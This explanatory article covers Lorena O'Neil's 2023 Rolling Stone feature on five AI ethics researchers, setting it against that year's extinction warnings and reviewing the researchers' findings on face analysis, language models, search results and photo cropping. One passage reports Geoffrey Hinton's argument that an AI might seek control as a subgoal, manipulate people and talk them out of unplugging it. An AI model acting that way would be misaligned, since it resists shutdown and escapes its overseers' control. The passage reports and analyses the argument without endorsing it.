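# Lorena O'Neil's Rolling Stone article "These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI"

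## What did the article argue, and what was it responding to?

"These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI" is a feature by the journalist Lorena O'Neil, published in Rolling Stone in August 2023. It profiles Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Rumman Chowdhury, Safiya Noble and Seeta Peña Gangadharan, five researchers who had warned about harms from artificial intelligence (AI) before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The feature came out a few months after some of the field's best-known scientists began saying publicly that AI might escape human control and even wipe out humanity. O'Neil contrasted these warnings with those of the five researchers. This account relies on published descriptions and quotations of the article.

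O'Neil is a Paraguayan-American freelance journalist who lives in Louisiana and writes features, profiles and investigations on culture, gender, inequity and politics, according to 1619 Education's contributor page, *Lorena O'Neil*. She is not an AI specialist, but she sometimes covers technology. Her Bluesky profile (2025) lists four subjects, in the order reproductive health, politics, culture and "tech".

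### The two camps and their vocabulary

AI ethics is the research community concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI. Its members study present harms, meaning damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest or exploited labour. Much of their work deals with algorithmic bias, systematic differences in how well or how fairly a system treats different groups. AI safety is the research community concerned mainly with keeping powerful AI under control and in line with human aims. Many of its members worry about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. "AI Doomers" is an often dismissive label for people who warn of this risk.

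In *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made the same distinction, calling the two sides "doomsayers" and "reformers". They counted Noble, Chowdhury, Buolamwini and Gebru among the reformers. They largely sided with that group, but added that a civilisation should be able to tackle more than one problem at a time.

These labels are rough. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call the division into two camps a caricature and object to both names. They point out that biased software used by police is a safety matter for the people it affects, and that whether to protect people in the distant future is itself an ethical question. Some researchers fit neither label. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, had spoken for years about biased data, automated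 weapons and lost jobs, and in 2023 he also joined the call for a pause in AI development.

### The warnings of spring 2023

That call came in March, in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit backed by Elon Musk. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Korn reported in *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*, a CNN wire story, that the institute published it two weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-4. GPT-4 is a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots are built on such models. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but it also angered researchers who worked on AI's social effects. Bristow and colleagues recount that these researchers thought it gave too much attention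 to speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google after a decade there. The news spread widely because his research on neural networks underlies much of today's AI and newspapers had long called him the "Godfather of AI". He had not signed the letter. He told CNN that a halt in America would not lead to one in China, and that he saw no way to stop progress.

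Hinton explained his reasons more fully to PBS NewsHour on 5 May (Bennett and Cuevas). He said he had always been free to speak at Google, but that people who work for a company tend to censor themselves. He listed fake news, polarisation and lost jobs as risks, and said many other people were already talking about these and about discrimination. He wanted to talk instead about the risk of a superintelligent AI taking control from people.

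Hinton argued that if people give an AI system a goal, they may also let it set subgoals, much as a traveller who wants to reach the airport first looks for a taxi. Gaining more control is a subgoal that helps with almost every other goal, and a capable system would quickly learn this. It might then seek power even for a reasonable task, and could do so by manipulating people, a skill it would have learned from everything they have written. Hinton compared humans to a two-year-old who is asked to choose between peas and cauliflower and does not realise that he could refuse both. When the interviewer asked whether a machine would need to be sentient to behave this way, Hinton set the question aside because his argument does not depend on the answer.

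The last and shortest of the warnings came on 30 May. It was a single sentence signed by more than 350 AI executives, researchers and engineers. *Brave (in a) new world*, a paper on chatbots in medicine, reproduces it. The signatories wanted governments and others to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The sentence contains nothing about discrimination or any other present harm.

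### The quarrel over Hinton's silence

Gebru had also worked at Google, where she co-led the Ethical AI group until 2020, when she lost her job after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Hinton was a senior figure at the company at the time. When he began giving interviews in May 2023, people who had sided with Gebru asked why he had not spoken up earlier.

On 2 May, the CNN presenter Jake Tapper asked Hinton whether he wished he had stood behind the whistleblowers more, including Gebru. According to the transcript (CNN, 2023), Hinton first corrected Tapper, who had taken Gebru for a man. He then said that her concerns were "rather different" from his own and that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. He added that the whistleblowers' concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking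 over.

A day later, the Associated Press report *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) carried a complaint from Margaret Mitchell, another former leader of Google's AI ethics team whom the company had forced out. Mitchell was upset that Hinton had not spoken up during his ten years in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's ouster. She said discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography of women were already hurting people. "He's skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off," she said, and she called it a privilege to be able to do so.

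Others put the grievance in terms of sex and race. The Daily Dot, a news site about internet culture, collected several of their posts in Thalen's *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and herself a former Google employee, wrote there that women "rang the AI alarm years ago" and had suffered retaliation for it. She went further in an interview, Fast Company Middle East's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, where she called Hinton's round of interviews a "redemption tour" and recalled no sign of support from him when she and others were organising inside Google. The people who had raised the earliest and most concrete concerns, she argued, were generally women, particularly Black women and other women of colour. (Google maintains that Whittaker chose to leave. Hinton did not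 respond to the magazine's request for comment.)

Critics mixed two complaints about Hinton. One user whom Thalen quotes held that he was raising "the very same" concerns that Gebru had lost her place at Google for raising. Hinton was right to tell Tapper that the concerns differ. Gebru's paper dealt with the social and ethical effects of language models, while his main fear was that machines would take control. The other complaint was that he had kept quiet while the company pushed out colleagues who raised concerns. Hinton did not dispute it. He said he had only recently come to believe that AI might soon outsmart people, which explains the timing of his warning but has no bearing on whether he could have defended Gebru in 2020. His remark that it is easier to speak after leaving comes closest to an answer. Whittaker replied, "If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong." She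 thought employees get more done by speaking up together while they still work for a company.

Hinton and Whittaker used the word "existential" differently. Hinton meant a threat to humanity as a whole. Whittaker meant a threat to somebody's existence, and she found it stunning that anyone could deny that harms to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers were existential. She heard Hinton's remark as "Those aren't existential to me". Both can be right in their own sense, since a harm can ruin many people's lives without endangering the species. Whittaker also saw no evidence that large models had a "spark of consciousness", and pointed out that people can still unplug the servers. Hinton's argument about subgoals doesn't require consciousness, but he did disagree about the servers, because he expected a sufficiently clever system to talk people out of unplugging them.

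The personal quarrel reflected a more general claim, the distraction hypothesis, that talk of existential risk draws attention or resources away from present harms. O'Brien reported in early May that some people already had this worry. People outside AI ethics shared it. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, in which Hinton had invested, told O'Brien that talk of extinction was harmful to "real pragmatic policy efforts". When PBS put the criticism to Hinton, he answered that he did not want to distract from the other risks, which were very important and which people should work on too. He wanted to add the threat of an AI takeover to the list, partly because he thought rival countries might cooperate against a shared danger. This was much more conciliatory than his remark to CNN three days earlier, which on its own gives a harsher picture of his position than the week's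 record supports.

### O'Neil's case

O'Neil's feature took up this quarrel three months later. It was online by 13 August, when the web developer Baldur Bjarnason linked to it in *These Women Warned Of AI's Dangers And Risks Long Before ChatGPT* (2023), a note titled with the article's other headline. The Social Science Research Council's entry for O'Neil's *These Women Tried to Warn Us about AI* (2023) gives the subheading as "Today the risks of artificial intelligence are clear", followed by the statement that the warning signs had been there all along.

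The longest description of the article's contents is a machine-written summary, Best of AI's *These Women Warned Of AI's Dangers And Risks Long Before ChatGPT* (2023). According to this summary, the five women argue that AI systems have bias and discrimination built into them and can worsen social inequality. They believe these harms are already happening, need urgent attention and are more pressing than the existential risks that "AI Doomers" talk about. They want regulation, more transparency from companies and a more diverse range of people building and governing AI, and they warn against relying too much on technical systems. They have also founded organisations to investigate how AI affects marginalised communities. A human cataloguer's one-sentence description of Rolling Stone's *These Women Tried to Warn Us about AI* in the We Count resource library, a Canadian collection on inclusive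 design, similarly names discrimination and bias as the critical issues and adds that the systems at fault "continue to run largely unchecked".

A summary like Best of AI's attributes one view to five researchers from different fields, who may not agree on whether present harms matter more than existential risk, or how strongly they hold that view. Bristow and colleagues cite O'Neil's article three times. The first two citations are for the claims that other people dismissed AI ethics researchers' concerns as less existentially serious, and that some of these researchers suffered professionally for speaking out. The wording of the first is so close to Hinton's reply on CNN that O'Neil very probably reported that exchange. The third citation is for the phrase "spicy autocorrect", a dismissive name for large language models. Bristow and colleagues say AI safety researchers object to the phrase,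 among other things, because they think it dismisses the possibility that such models could become the basis of autonomous agents. So the article contained at least one judgement about what the technology could do, as well as judgements about whom it was hurting. These need separate support, because someone can think that biased systems deserve attention first and still expect language models to become very capable.

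*Today the risks of artificial intelligence are clear*, a thread on the forum Lemmy in which anonymous readers discussed the article, contains a few more lines from it but is a weak source. One reader quotes a speaker, whom the thread doesn't name, on people who are wealthy enough, "white enough to get out of it", or male enough. The same reader remembered the article treating the worsening of racism and sexism as the real existential threat, which would put O'Neil's interviewees close to Whittaker's use of "existential". The reader also quotes a passage giving Google's side, in which Jeff Dean, the company's head of AI, conceded that Gebru's paper "surveyed valid concerns about LLMs" (large language models) but said it "ignored too much relevant research".

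The arguments about harm, regulation and diversity are reportedly the women's own. O'Neil and her editors chose the five women and wrote the headline and subheading, thereby claiming that these researchers saw the danger early and that the public failed to listen. In the descriptions, that danger is discrimination and inequality. None mentions any of the five warning early that AI would escape human control, so the "risks" that the subheading presents as clear by August 2023 were not the ones that had prompted Hinton's television appearances in May.

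## What had the five researchers found before ChatGPT?

The five women based their warnings on different kinds of research. Buolamwini and Gebru measured how well commercial software worked on different groups of people, and Chowdhury's team at Twitter did the same with one of the company's own systems. Gebru and her co-authors also reviewed other researchers' findings on language models. Noble examined search results, and Gangadharan and her partners interviewed people about the data institutions kept on them.

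### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested software that labels faces in photographs as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold such software to other businesses.

Buolamwini and Gebru first needed a new set of faces, because two collections that developers commonly used for testing were 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one collection, so software could fail badly on them and still get a good overall score. The researchers gathered the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist sorted the faces into the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker.

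Overall, the three products labelled between 87.9% and 93.7% of the faces correctly. The results for separate groups were much less even. Scaled up to 1,000 faces from each group, the error rates give these numbers of wrong labels:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 347 | 120 | 71 | 3 |
| Face++ | 345 | 7 | 60 | 8 |
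| Microsoft | 208 | 60 | 17 | 0 |

IBM's software would thus mislabel 344 more people among 1,000 darker-skinned women than among 1,000 lighter-skinned men. Tossing a coin would produce about 500 errors in each group. The actual groups were smaller, and IBM's product mislabeled about 94 of some 270 darker-skinned women and about one of some 385 lighter-skinned men. The difference between the two error rates is more reliable than their ratio. The women's rate was more than 100 times higher, but that figure depends on a single mislabeled man.

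(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which would normally mean the share of a product's "female" labels that were wrong. The published totals add up only if it means the share of each group's faces that the product mislabelled, so the table uses that meaning.)

Photographs from the African parliaments were on average lower in quality, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women and none of the other South African members. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour was the whole cause, because they thought darker skin might go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting oneself as a man or woman, that were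 rare in the companies' training data. The Face++ results support their caution, since that product did about equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men.

The study tested how well software labelled faces as male or female, but not how well it identified people. Buolamwini and Gebru did warn, however, that someone could be falsely accused because software had confidently matched the wrong person to security video.

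### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software. Its 2019 study used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, and it has continued to test new products since. The software compares a photograph with those in a database, gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. The threshold is the same for everyone, so a product that tends to give high scores to photographs of two different women from the same region will produce more false matches for women from that region.

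Large gaps like these still exist. Among the examples in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, false matches were about 19 times as common for West African women as for East European women, and about 200 times as common for East Asian women. In another example the rate was no more than three times the East European one, so the choice of product matters a great deal. NIST cautions that the figures do not carry over to other databases, because a group with more people in the database has more chances of a false match. Group size may explain part of the East Asian figure, since the test database held over three times as many East Asian as East European women, but it can't explain the West African figure, since the database held fewer than half as many West African as East European women.

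Better photography would help with only some of these errors. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, poor lighting of dark-skinned people can make software miss a true match, but false matches between different people occur even with good pictures. One possible cause NIST gives is a shortage of faces from the affected group in the training data, which Buolamwini and Gebru also suspected.

Accuracy has nevertheless improved. NIST slides that follow one American company's products from 2017 to 2026 report "broad durable gains" and list the continued use of old software as a risk. Fairness also shows signs of improving in software that, like the products in *Gender Shades*, estimates a person's traits from their face without identifying them. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports shrinking gaps between groups among the newest age-estimation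 products.

Police often search without a threshold, so the software returns the most similar faces in the database even if the right person isn't among them. A human reviewer then has to decide whether any of them is a match. Several recent lawsuits allege that officers failed at this step. In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four young children. She spent six months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Her complaint alleges that the police had no evidence to support the match, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026).

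A similar case in Kentucky has already produced a ruling. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges a year later, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit against the detective. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Vizcay Osorio alleges in his complaint that the department's own policy allowed officers to use a face recognition match as a lead but not as proof of identity.

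Other suits are under way in Florida and against the police in Reno, Nevada. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, says liability in the Reno case depends on how the police trained their officers. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years.

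Buolamwini and Gebru warned about false accusations, and police have since arrested people after trusting wrong facial recognition matches. These arrests alone do not show that dark-skinned people are at higher risk, because that would require knowing how many searches the police ran on each group. NIST's tests are better evidence of unequal error rates.

### On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots

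By 2020 language models were growing fast. BERT, a Google model that researchers used widely, had 340 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). OpenAI's GPT-3, released less than two years later, had 175 billion. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether such models could be too big. They argued from other people's results rather than new experiments.

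Part of the argument is about environmental harm. One earlier study had estimated that a particular training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That procedure included an automated search through many possible designs, so it used far more energy than ordinary training. Training a basic version of BERT was estimated to use about as much energy as a flight across America. Bender and colleagues were more concerned with who would be harmed, pointing out that people in the Maldives or Sudan would suffer from climate change while companies built their largest models for English speakers.

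They also argued that a huge amount of text from the internet does not represent everyone. The developers of GPT-2 collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of the forum's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering could make this worse. One large dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex, which would have removed pages that gay and transgender people had written for each other. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could afford to document.

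People who talk to each other form ideas about what the other person knows and intends. A language model, in the paper's account, has only ever seen words, and it joins sequences of them according to how likely they are, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". The paper's title comes from this description, in which "stochastic" means governed by chance. Readers supply the meaning themselves, as they do with all language, and may then trust text for which nobody is accountable. In the paper's example of the danger, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software mistranslated his Facebook greeting, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them".

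Several of the warnings were about deliberate misuse. Extremists could fill message boards with machine-written posts so that recruits would think they had joined a large group. Users could get a model to repeat personal information from its training data, and experiments had already shown that larger models were more vulnerable to this.

### How Gebru left Google

Gebru and Google agree that she left after the company asked her to withdraw this paper, as Fortune (2020) reported. They disagree about whether she resigned.

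Jeff Dean gave Google's version in an email to staff, which Platformer published in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, along with an email Gebru had sent to colleagues. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. When reviewers rejected it, Gebru set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone Dean and another manager had consulted. According to Dean, she wrote that she would otherwise leave and "work on an end date", and Google accepted her resignation.

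Gebru answered on Twitter that she had asked to negotiate her last day once she was back from holiday. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Google cut off her email before she returned. In a later interview with the magazine, she said that she had been fired and had heard the news from her own staff. She also disputed that the paper was submitted in a hurry, saying she had told the company's public relations and policy staff about it before writing it and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. Managers then ordered her to retract it without telling her who had objected. She spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply, and a vice-president responded by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the authors' names off it.

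In both accounts, Gebru raised the possibility of leaving and Google chose the day. "Resignation" is a poor word for that, since the two sides had not agreed on a date. Google also reportedly objected that her email to colleagues did not meet its expectations of a manager, which is a reason for dismissing someone. But "fired" omits a fact in Dean's version, that she had set conditions for staying. By mid-December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against what they called "unprecedented research censorship".

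The published paper names only four authors, one of them the fictitious "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In the slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) credited Margaret Mitchell and three other colleagues whom the paper does not name.

Dean accused the paper of ignoring research on more efficient models and ways of reducing bias. The version they published in March 2021, which may differ from the draft he rejected, does discuss efficiency, including ways of shrinking a model while keeping most of its performance. It contains little about correcting bias in an existing model, and the approach it proposes is choosing the data more carefully at the start. Dean's point about efficiency was fair but incomplete. Efficient methods reduce the energy a given model needs, but total energy use also depends on the size of the models companies build and how many people use them.

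Some of the paper's warnings have held up better than others. The warnings that people would take fluent text at face value, and that others would use it to deceive, no longer sound speculative. The paper's evidence of bias comes from models of 2018 to 2020, such as BERT and GPT-2, so it can't show how biased today's systems are. The claim about meaning is the most disputed. Models have become much larger and far more capable since 2021, so the paper's phrase "haphazardly stitching together" words poorly describes what they can do. Bender and her colleagues could reply that they never judged understanding by performance, because they thought a model could pass tests of understanding without understanding anything. That makes their claim hard to refute by experiment. The practical warnings don't depend on this claim, because a reader can rely too much on a false answer whether or not the system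 understood the question.

### Noble on search results

Bender and colleagues expected biased language models to make search engines worse, and cited harms that Noble had documented. When a search for a group brings up negative stereotypes, the results reinforce them and can hurt people in that group.

The best-known example in Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) is a Google search for "black girls", which in the early 2010s returned pornography near the top of the results. Noble argued that Google, which depends on advertising, presented its rankings as neutral when they reflected commercial interests and prejudice. She saw the search result as an example of this, not as an isolated technical fault.

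Google later changed the results for that phrase, so the example is out of date. The change may not answer Noble's criticism, because a company can fix one embarrassing search without changing its ranking methods or business model. Noble collected and interpreted particular searches, which can prove that a harmful result appeared but not how often users saw such results across all searches.

### The audit of Twitter's photo cropping

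Chowdhury's best-known work at Twitter began with complaints from users. Since 2018 the company had used software to crop large photographs for the timeline. The software, trained on records of where people look in a picture, scored every part of a photograph and placed the crop around the highest-scoring point. In autumn 2020 users posted examples in which the crop showed a white face instead of a black one.

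Twitter at first responded, in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, that its own tests had not shown racial or gender bias. Those tests used 200 trials for each pair of groups. With so few trials, chance alone can shift the result by about seven percentage points in either direction, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate bias.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, repeated the test with 10,000 trials for each pair of groups, which cut the margin of error to one percentage point. In each trial they joined photographs of two celebrities from different groups side by side and recorded which one the software favoured. Chowdhury, then a director of software engineering, announced the results in a company blog post, *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), as Saint-Vil (2021) reported in *Twitter reveals image-cropping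 algorithm was biased toward white people and women*. According to the post, the results deviated from an even split by 8% in favour of women over men and 4% in favour of white over black people, so the software chose the woman in about 58 of 100 pairs of a woman and a man, and the white person in about 54 of 100 pairs of a white and a black person. The racial gap was wider among women (7%) than among men (2%).

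These gaps are much smaller than those in *Gender Shades*, but the software could magnify them because it always cropped around the highest-scoring point, even if another face scored almost as high. Everyone who posted the same photograph therefore got the same crop, with the same person missing. Contrast may explain part of the racial preference. When Yee and colleagues had the software score each photograph without joining it to another, the preference for white men over black men reversed.

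Users had also complained that the software cropped pictures of women to their bodies. Yee and colleagues found little sign of this. In 100 photographs of each sex, no more than three crops missed the head, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. But in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane ran 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events through the software, and 138 of the crops, or 41%, focused on the body. Google's and Apple's cropping software hardly ever did this with the same pictures. Prabhu and colleagues had chosen photographs with company logos in the background because they had noticed that such pictures went wrong, so their 41% does not apply to ordinary photographs. Both teams found that lettering and logos drew the crop away from the face. A woman whose picture the software cropped this way would still have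 had good reason to object.

Of the problems the five researchers worked on, this one came closest to being fully fixed. Twitter had begun testing uncropped photographs in March 2021, and by the time of Chowdhury's announcement it was showing standard-sized pictures in full to everyone on its phone apps. The company concluded that how to crop a picture "is a decision best made by people". Twitter could easily give up the software, unlike a police force that relies on face recognition or a company whose main product is a language model.

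### Gangadharan and Our Data Bodies

Gangadharan studies how automated systems and the records they use can shut people out of work, housing or public services. With Our Data Bodies, a project she runs with other researchers and community organisers, she helped interview residents of poor neighbourhoods in Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles. The team asked what happened to the information people had to give landlords, employers, welfare offices and the police. One institution could pass a criminal record or an old debt on to the next, often without the person knowing who had shared it or how to correct it.

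Interviews like these can show how an error affects the person it concerns, which an error rate doesn't measure. They can't establish how often such exclusion happens, or how much of it is due to software rather than the officials who use it. The recent arrests fit what Gangadharan's interviewees described. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Osorio only after he showed that he had been somewhere else, and Lipps lost six months of her life to a mistaken match.

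## How did readers and researchers respond?

Few responses to O'Neil's article can be found. One research paper cites it several times, five anonymous people argued about it on a forum, and two online libraries and a college reading list include it. Bjarnason linked to it without comment. No response can be found from the five women or from an AI safety writer. Some of them may well have posted about it on social media, where posts soon disappear from view.

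The Social Science Research Council added O'Neil's article to a citation library without describing it. We Count, the Canadian collection on inclusive design, files it under AI ethics and policy, tags it with terms such as "bias" and "fairness", and rates it as intermediate reading. A reading list from the Macaulay Honors College, part of the City University of New York, includes both the article and an essay by Cal Newport on why AI didn't transform people's lives in 2025, so someone there was still recommending the article more than two years after it came out. The list also has an introduction to large language models "without the hype", a glossary, and a series of public panels on subjects such as AI's environmental costs, but no titles that mention existential risk.

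### A source for opposing complaints

Bristow and colleagues made the fullest use of the article. Their paper, revised in September 2024, collects the complaints that AI ethics and AI safety researchers have about each other. They call the two sides "Ethics" and "Alignment", capitalized to show that these are stereotypes they do not endorse.

The paper by Bristow and colleagues cites O'Neil three times. Two of the citations rely on her reporting to support complaints by AI ethics researchers about how others had treated them. The third, for "spicy autocorrect", uses the article itself as an example of what AI safety researchers complain about. They say that their critics dismiss the danger without good arguments and often use insults instead, calling concern about it fearmongering, a fetish or a kind of religion.

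The complaint is a fair criticism of the phrase, which isn't an argument. It is less fair to Gebru, who had argued at length in the stochastic parrots paper that language models have no access to meaning. But that argument doesn't address the worry Bristow and colleagues report, that such models could become the basis of agents that act on their own. The AI safety researchers were right on this point, because an agent can do damage whether or not it understands anything, and developers have since built agents on these models.

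Both sides also say they have been punished for raising concerns in good faith. O'Neil's article is a public source for the AI ethics side's claim, which matters because Bristow and colleagues withhold several other references to protect the people involved. These include their source for the charge that somebody dismissed AI ethics concerns as politically one-sided "pet issues", so readers cannot check that example.

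### Are there really two camps?

Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that AI safety and AI ethics researchers disagree, and say one root difference is probably how likely they think AI is to escape human control. AI safety researchers generally think that, if the technology keeps developing, people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control. AI ethics researchers consider this extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future, if not impossible. The groups also tend to hold different values. Much AI safety work aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Researchers who agreed on how likely each harm is could therefore still disagree about which problem to fund.

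According to the paper, the idea that these differences determine everything else a person thinks about AI is a caricature. People also disagree about whether AI will soon be able to do most economically useful work, whether the power of a few AI companies is bad for democracy, and whether it is dangerous to publish powerful models for anyone to download. Many hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. The two labels also leave out groups such as "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster, as well as security specialists, regulators and open-source programmers. Both the political left and the political right include people who share the fear of uncontrollable AI and people who doubt it.

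According to Bristow and colleagues, the two groups also agree on a good deal. Both want strong regulation, support many of the same proposals, think technology companies usually fail to take ethics seriously, and expect that flaws built into AI now will be harder to remove later.

This is a good argument against sorting every researcher into one of two blocs. O'Neil's contrast can still be true, because five women can share a view even if their field does not divide neatly. Her readers would be mistaken only if they took the five to speak for all of AI ethics, or Hinton for all of AI safety. The paper says that the press and social media overstate the conflict, but it does not accuse O'Neil of doing so.

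Bristow and colleagues worry that people may start to conform to the caricature. When opinions come in fixed bundles, it is easier to stereotype opponents and harder to find common ground with them. They say this sorting makes destructive conflict more likely, but the three studies they cite are about civil wars and only loosely support a prediction about researchers who criticise each other in articles and posts. The comparison with climate change and the Covid pandemic is closer, since political division hindered a common response to both.

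As a remedy, they recommend what they call "surprising validators", people who say openly when the other side is right. An AI ethics researcher might admit that some of the excitement about AI is justified, or an AI safety researcher might criticise colleagues who dismiss any harm short of extinction. Hinton came close to doing this in his PBS interview.

### Race, sex and the truth of a warning

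The forum discussion is the only place where readers argued about the article at any length. One of the five participants agreed with much of it and wanted strict conditions on police use of such software, but objected to explaining people's views and actions by their race and sex. This reader singled out the line about those who are wealthy, white or male enough to escape the harm, and thought wealth and class were a better measure of privilege. The objection was partly personal. The reader wrote that a group of strangers had attacked them outside a library when they were a child, and blamed this way of talking for the attack.

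Two others disagreed. One pointed out that the women had made careers in AI and published informed criticism, and added that their experience "isn't something you or I could provide". The other recalled that people on the early internet assumed everyone was a straight white man and harassed those who made it clear they weren't. The discussion then turned to insults. The critic's main comment received 14 votes in favour and one against, and a comment defending the women's expertise received 18 in favour and six against. This small audience was divided and can't represent the public.

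The critic was right that a speaker's race and sex do not make a claim true or false. Buolamwini and Gebru's error rates would have been the same if two white men had measured them, and anyone can repeat the test. Hinton's argument about subgoals also doesn't depend on who he is. But the replies were about what people notice in the first place. Good overall scores had hidden the software's failures until two Black women looked at each group separately. This fits the claim that experience affects what people notice, though one case can't prove that other researchers would have missed the problem.

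Wealth, the critic's preferred measure, does not explain those results. The faces in *Gender Shades* belonged to members of parliament, who are rarely poor. Wealth is more relevant to the harms that Gangadharan's project recorded in poor neighbourhoods. But the line the critic disliked wrongly implies that being rich, white or male is enough on its own to avoid harm. That is roughly true of white men when software labels faces, but being white and male does not protect a poor man from a landlord who has seen his debts.

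AI ethics researchers make a similar argument about the field of AI safety. As Bristow and colleagues summarise it, the field draws mostly on highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds and a few elite universities. The argument is that these men may believe they are acting impartially for all of humanity, but they miss how urgent other people's problems are. Bender put it more sharply in an essay their paper quotes, writing that elites are unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first".

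If Bender is right, that would explain why a well-off researcher fears extinction more than a wrongful arrest, but it would not show that the fear is mistaken. Whether AI could cause extinction depends on what AI systems become able to do and how well people can control them, not on why someone worries about it.

Bristow and colleagues respond that people from many demographic groups take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously, citing a survey of the American public. This weakens the idea that only privileged people worry about it, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who does the research and sets its priorities. The paper concedes that differences in background and privilege may account for some of the difference in values. The demographic argument is strongest on this point, because no experiment can settle how to weigh a wrongful arrest today against a small chance of catastrophe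 later, and people who have never had to fear such an arrest may underrate it. They have good reason to consult others before calling their priorities impartial.

Gebru has extended the argument from people's backgrounds to the origins of their ideas. She and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise a group of overlapping movements they call TESCREAL, which includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give people in the far future the same moral weight as people alive today.) Some AI ethics researchers trace these movements back to eugenics and hold that their influence discredits AI safety research. Bristow and colleagues reply that a research field can outgrow objectionable origins, and that people can want to keep AI under control without sharing any particular vision of humanity's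 future. They also note that the critics themselves are uncertain how many AI researchers believe in these ideas. Their reply is convincing on the technical problem, but it leaves open how much such beliefs influence which problems get funded.

### The same contrast in other writing

Other writers have drawn O'Neil's contrast with no visible connection to her article. Two months later, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders divided "doomsayers" from "reformers" in the essay on Schneier on Security, which first appeared in the New York Times. They admitted that they had no census, but noticed that many leading reformers were women, people of colour or LGBTQ. They thought these reformers often knew how it feels to be harmed by an algorithm. O'Neil's defenders made the same point on the forum.

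Schneier and Sanders also describe a third group, the "warriors", who talk about AI in terms of national security and competition with China, some out of real concern and others because they stand to make money. They saw the dispute as a struggle over power, resources and accountability, and proposed a publicly run AI project as a counterweight to the companies. No group like the warriors appears in the published descriptions of O'Neil's article. Contrasting present harms with extinction makes this group easy to overlook, although governments and military contractors may have more influence over AI than either group of researchers.

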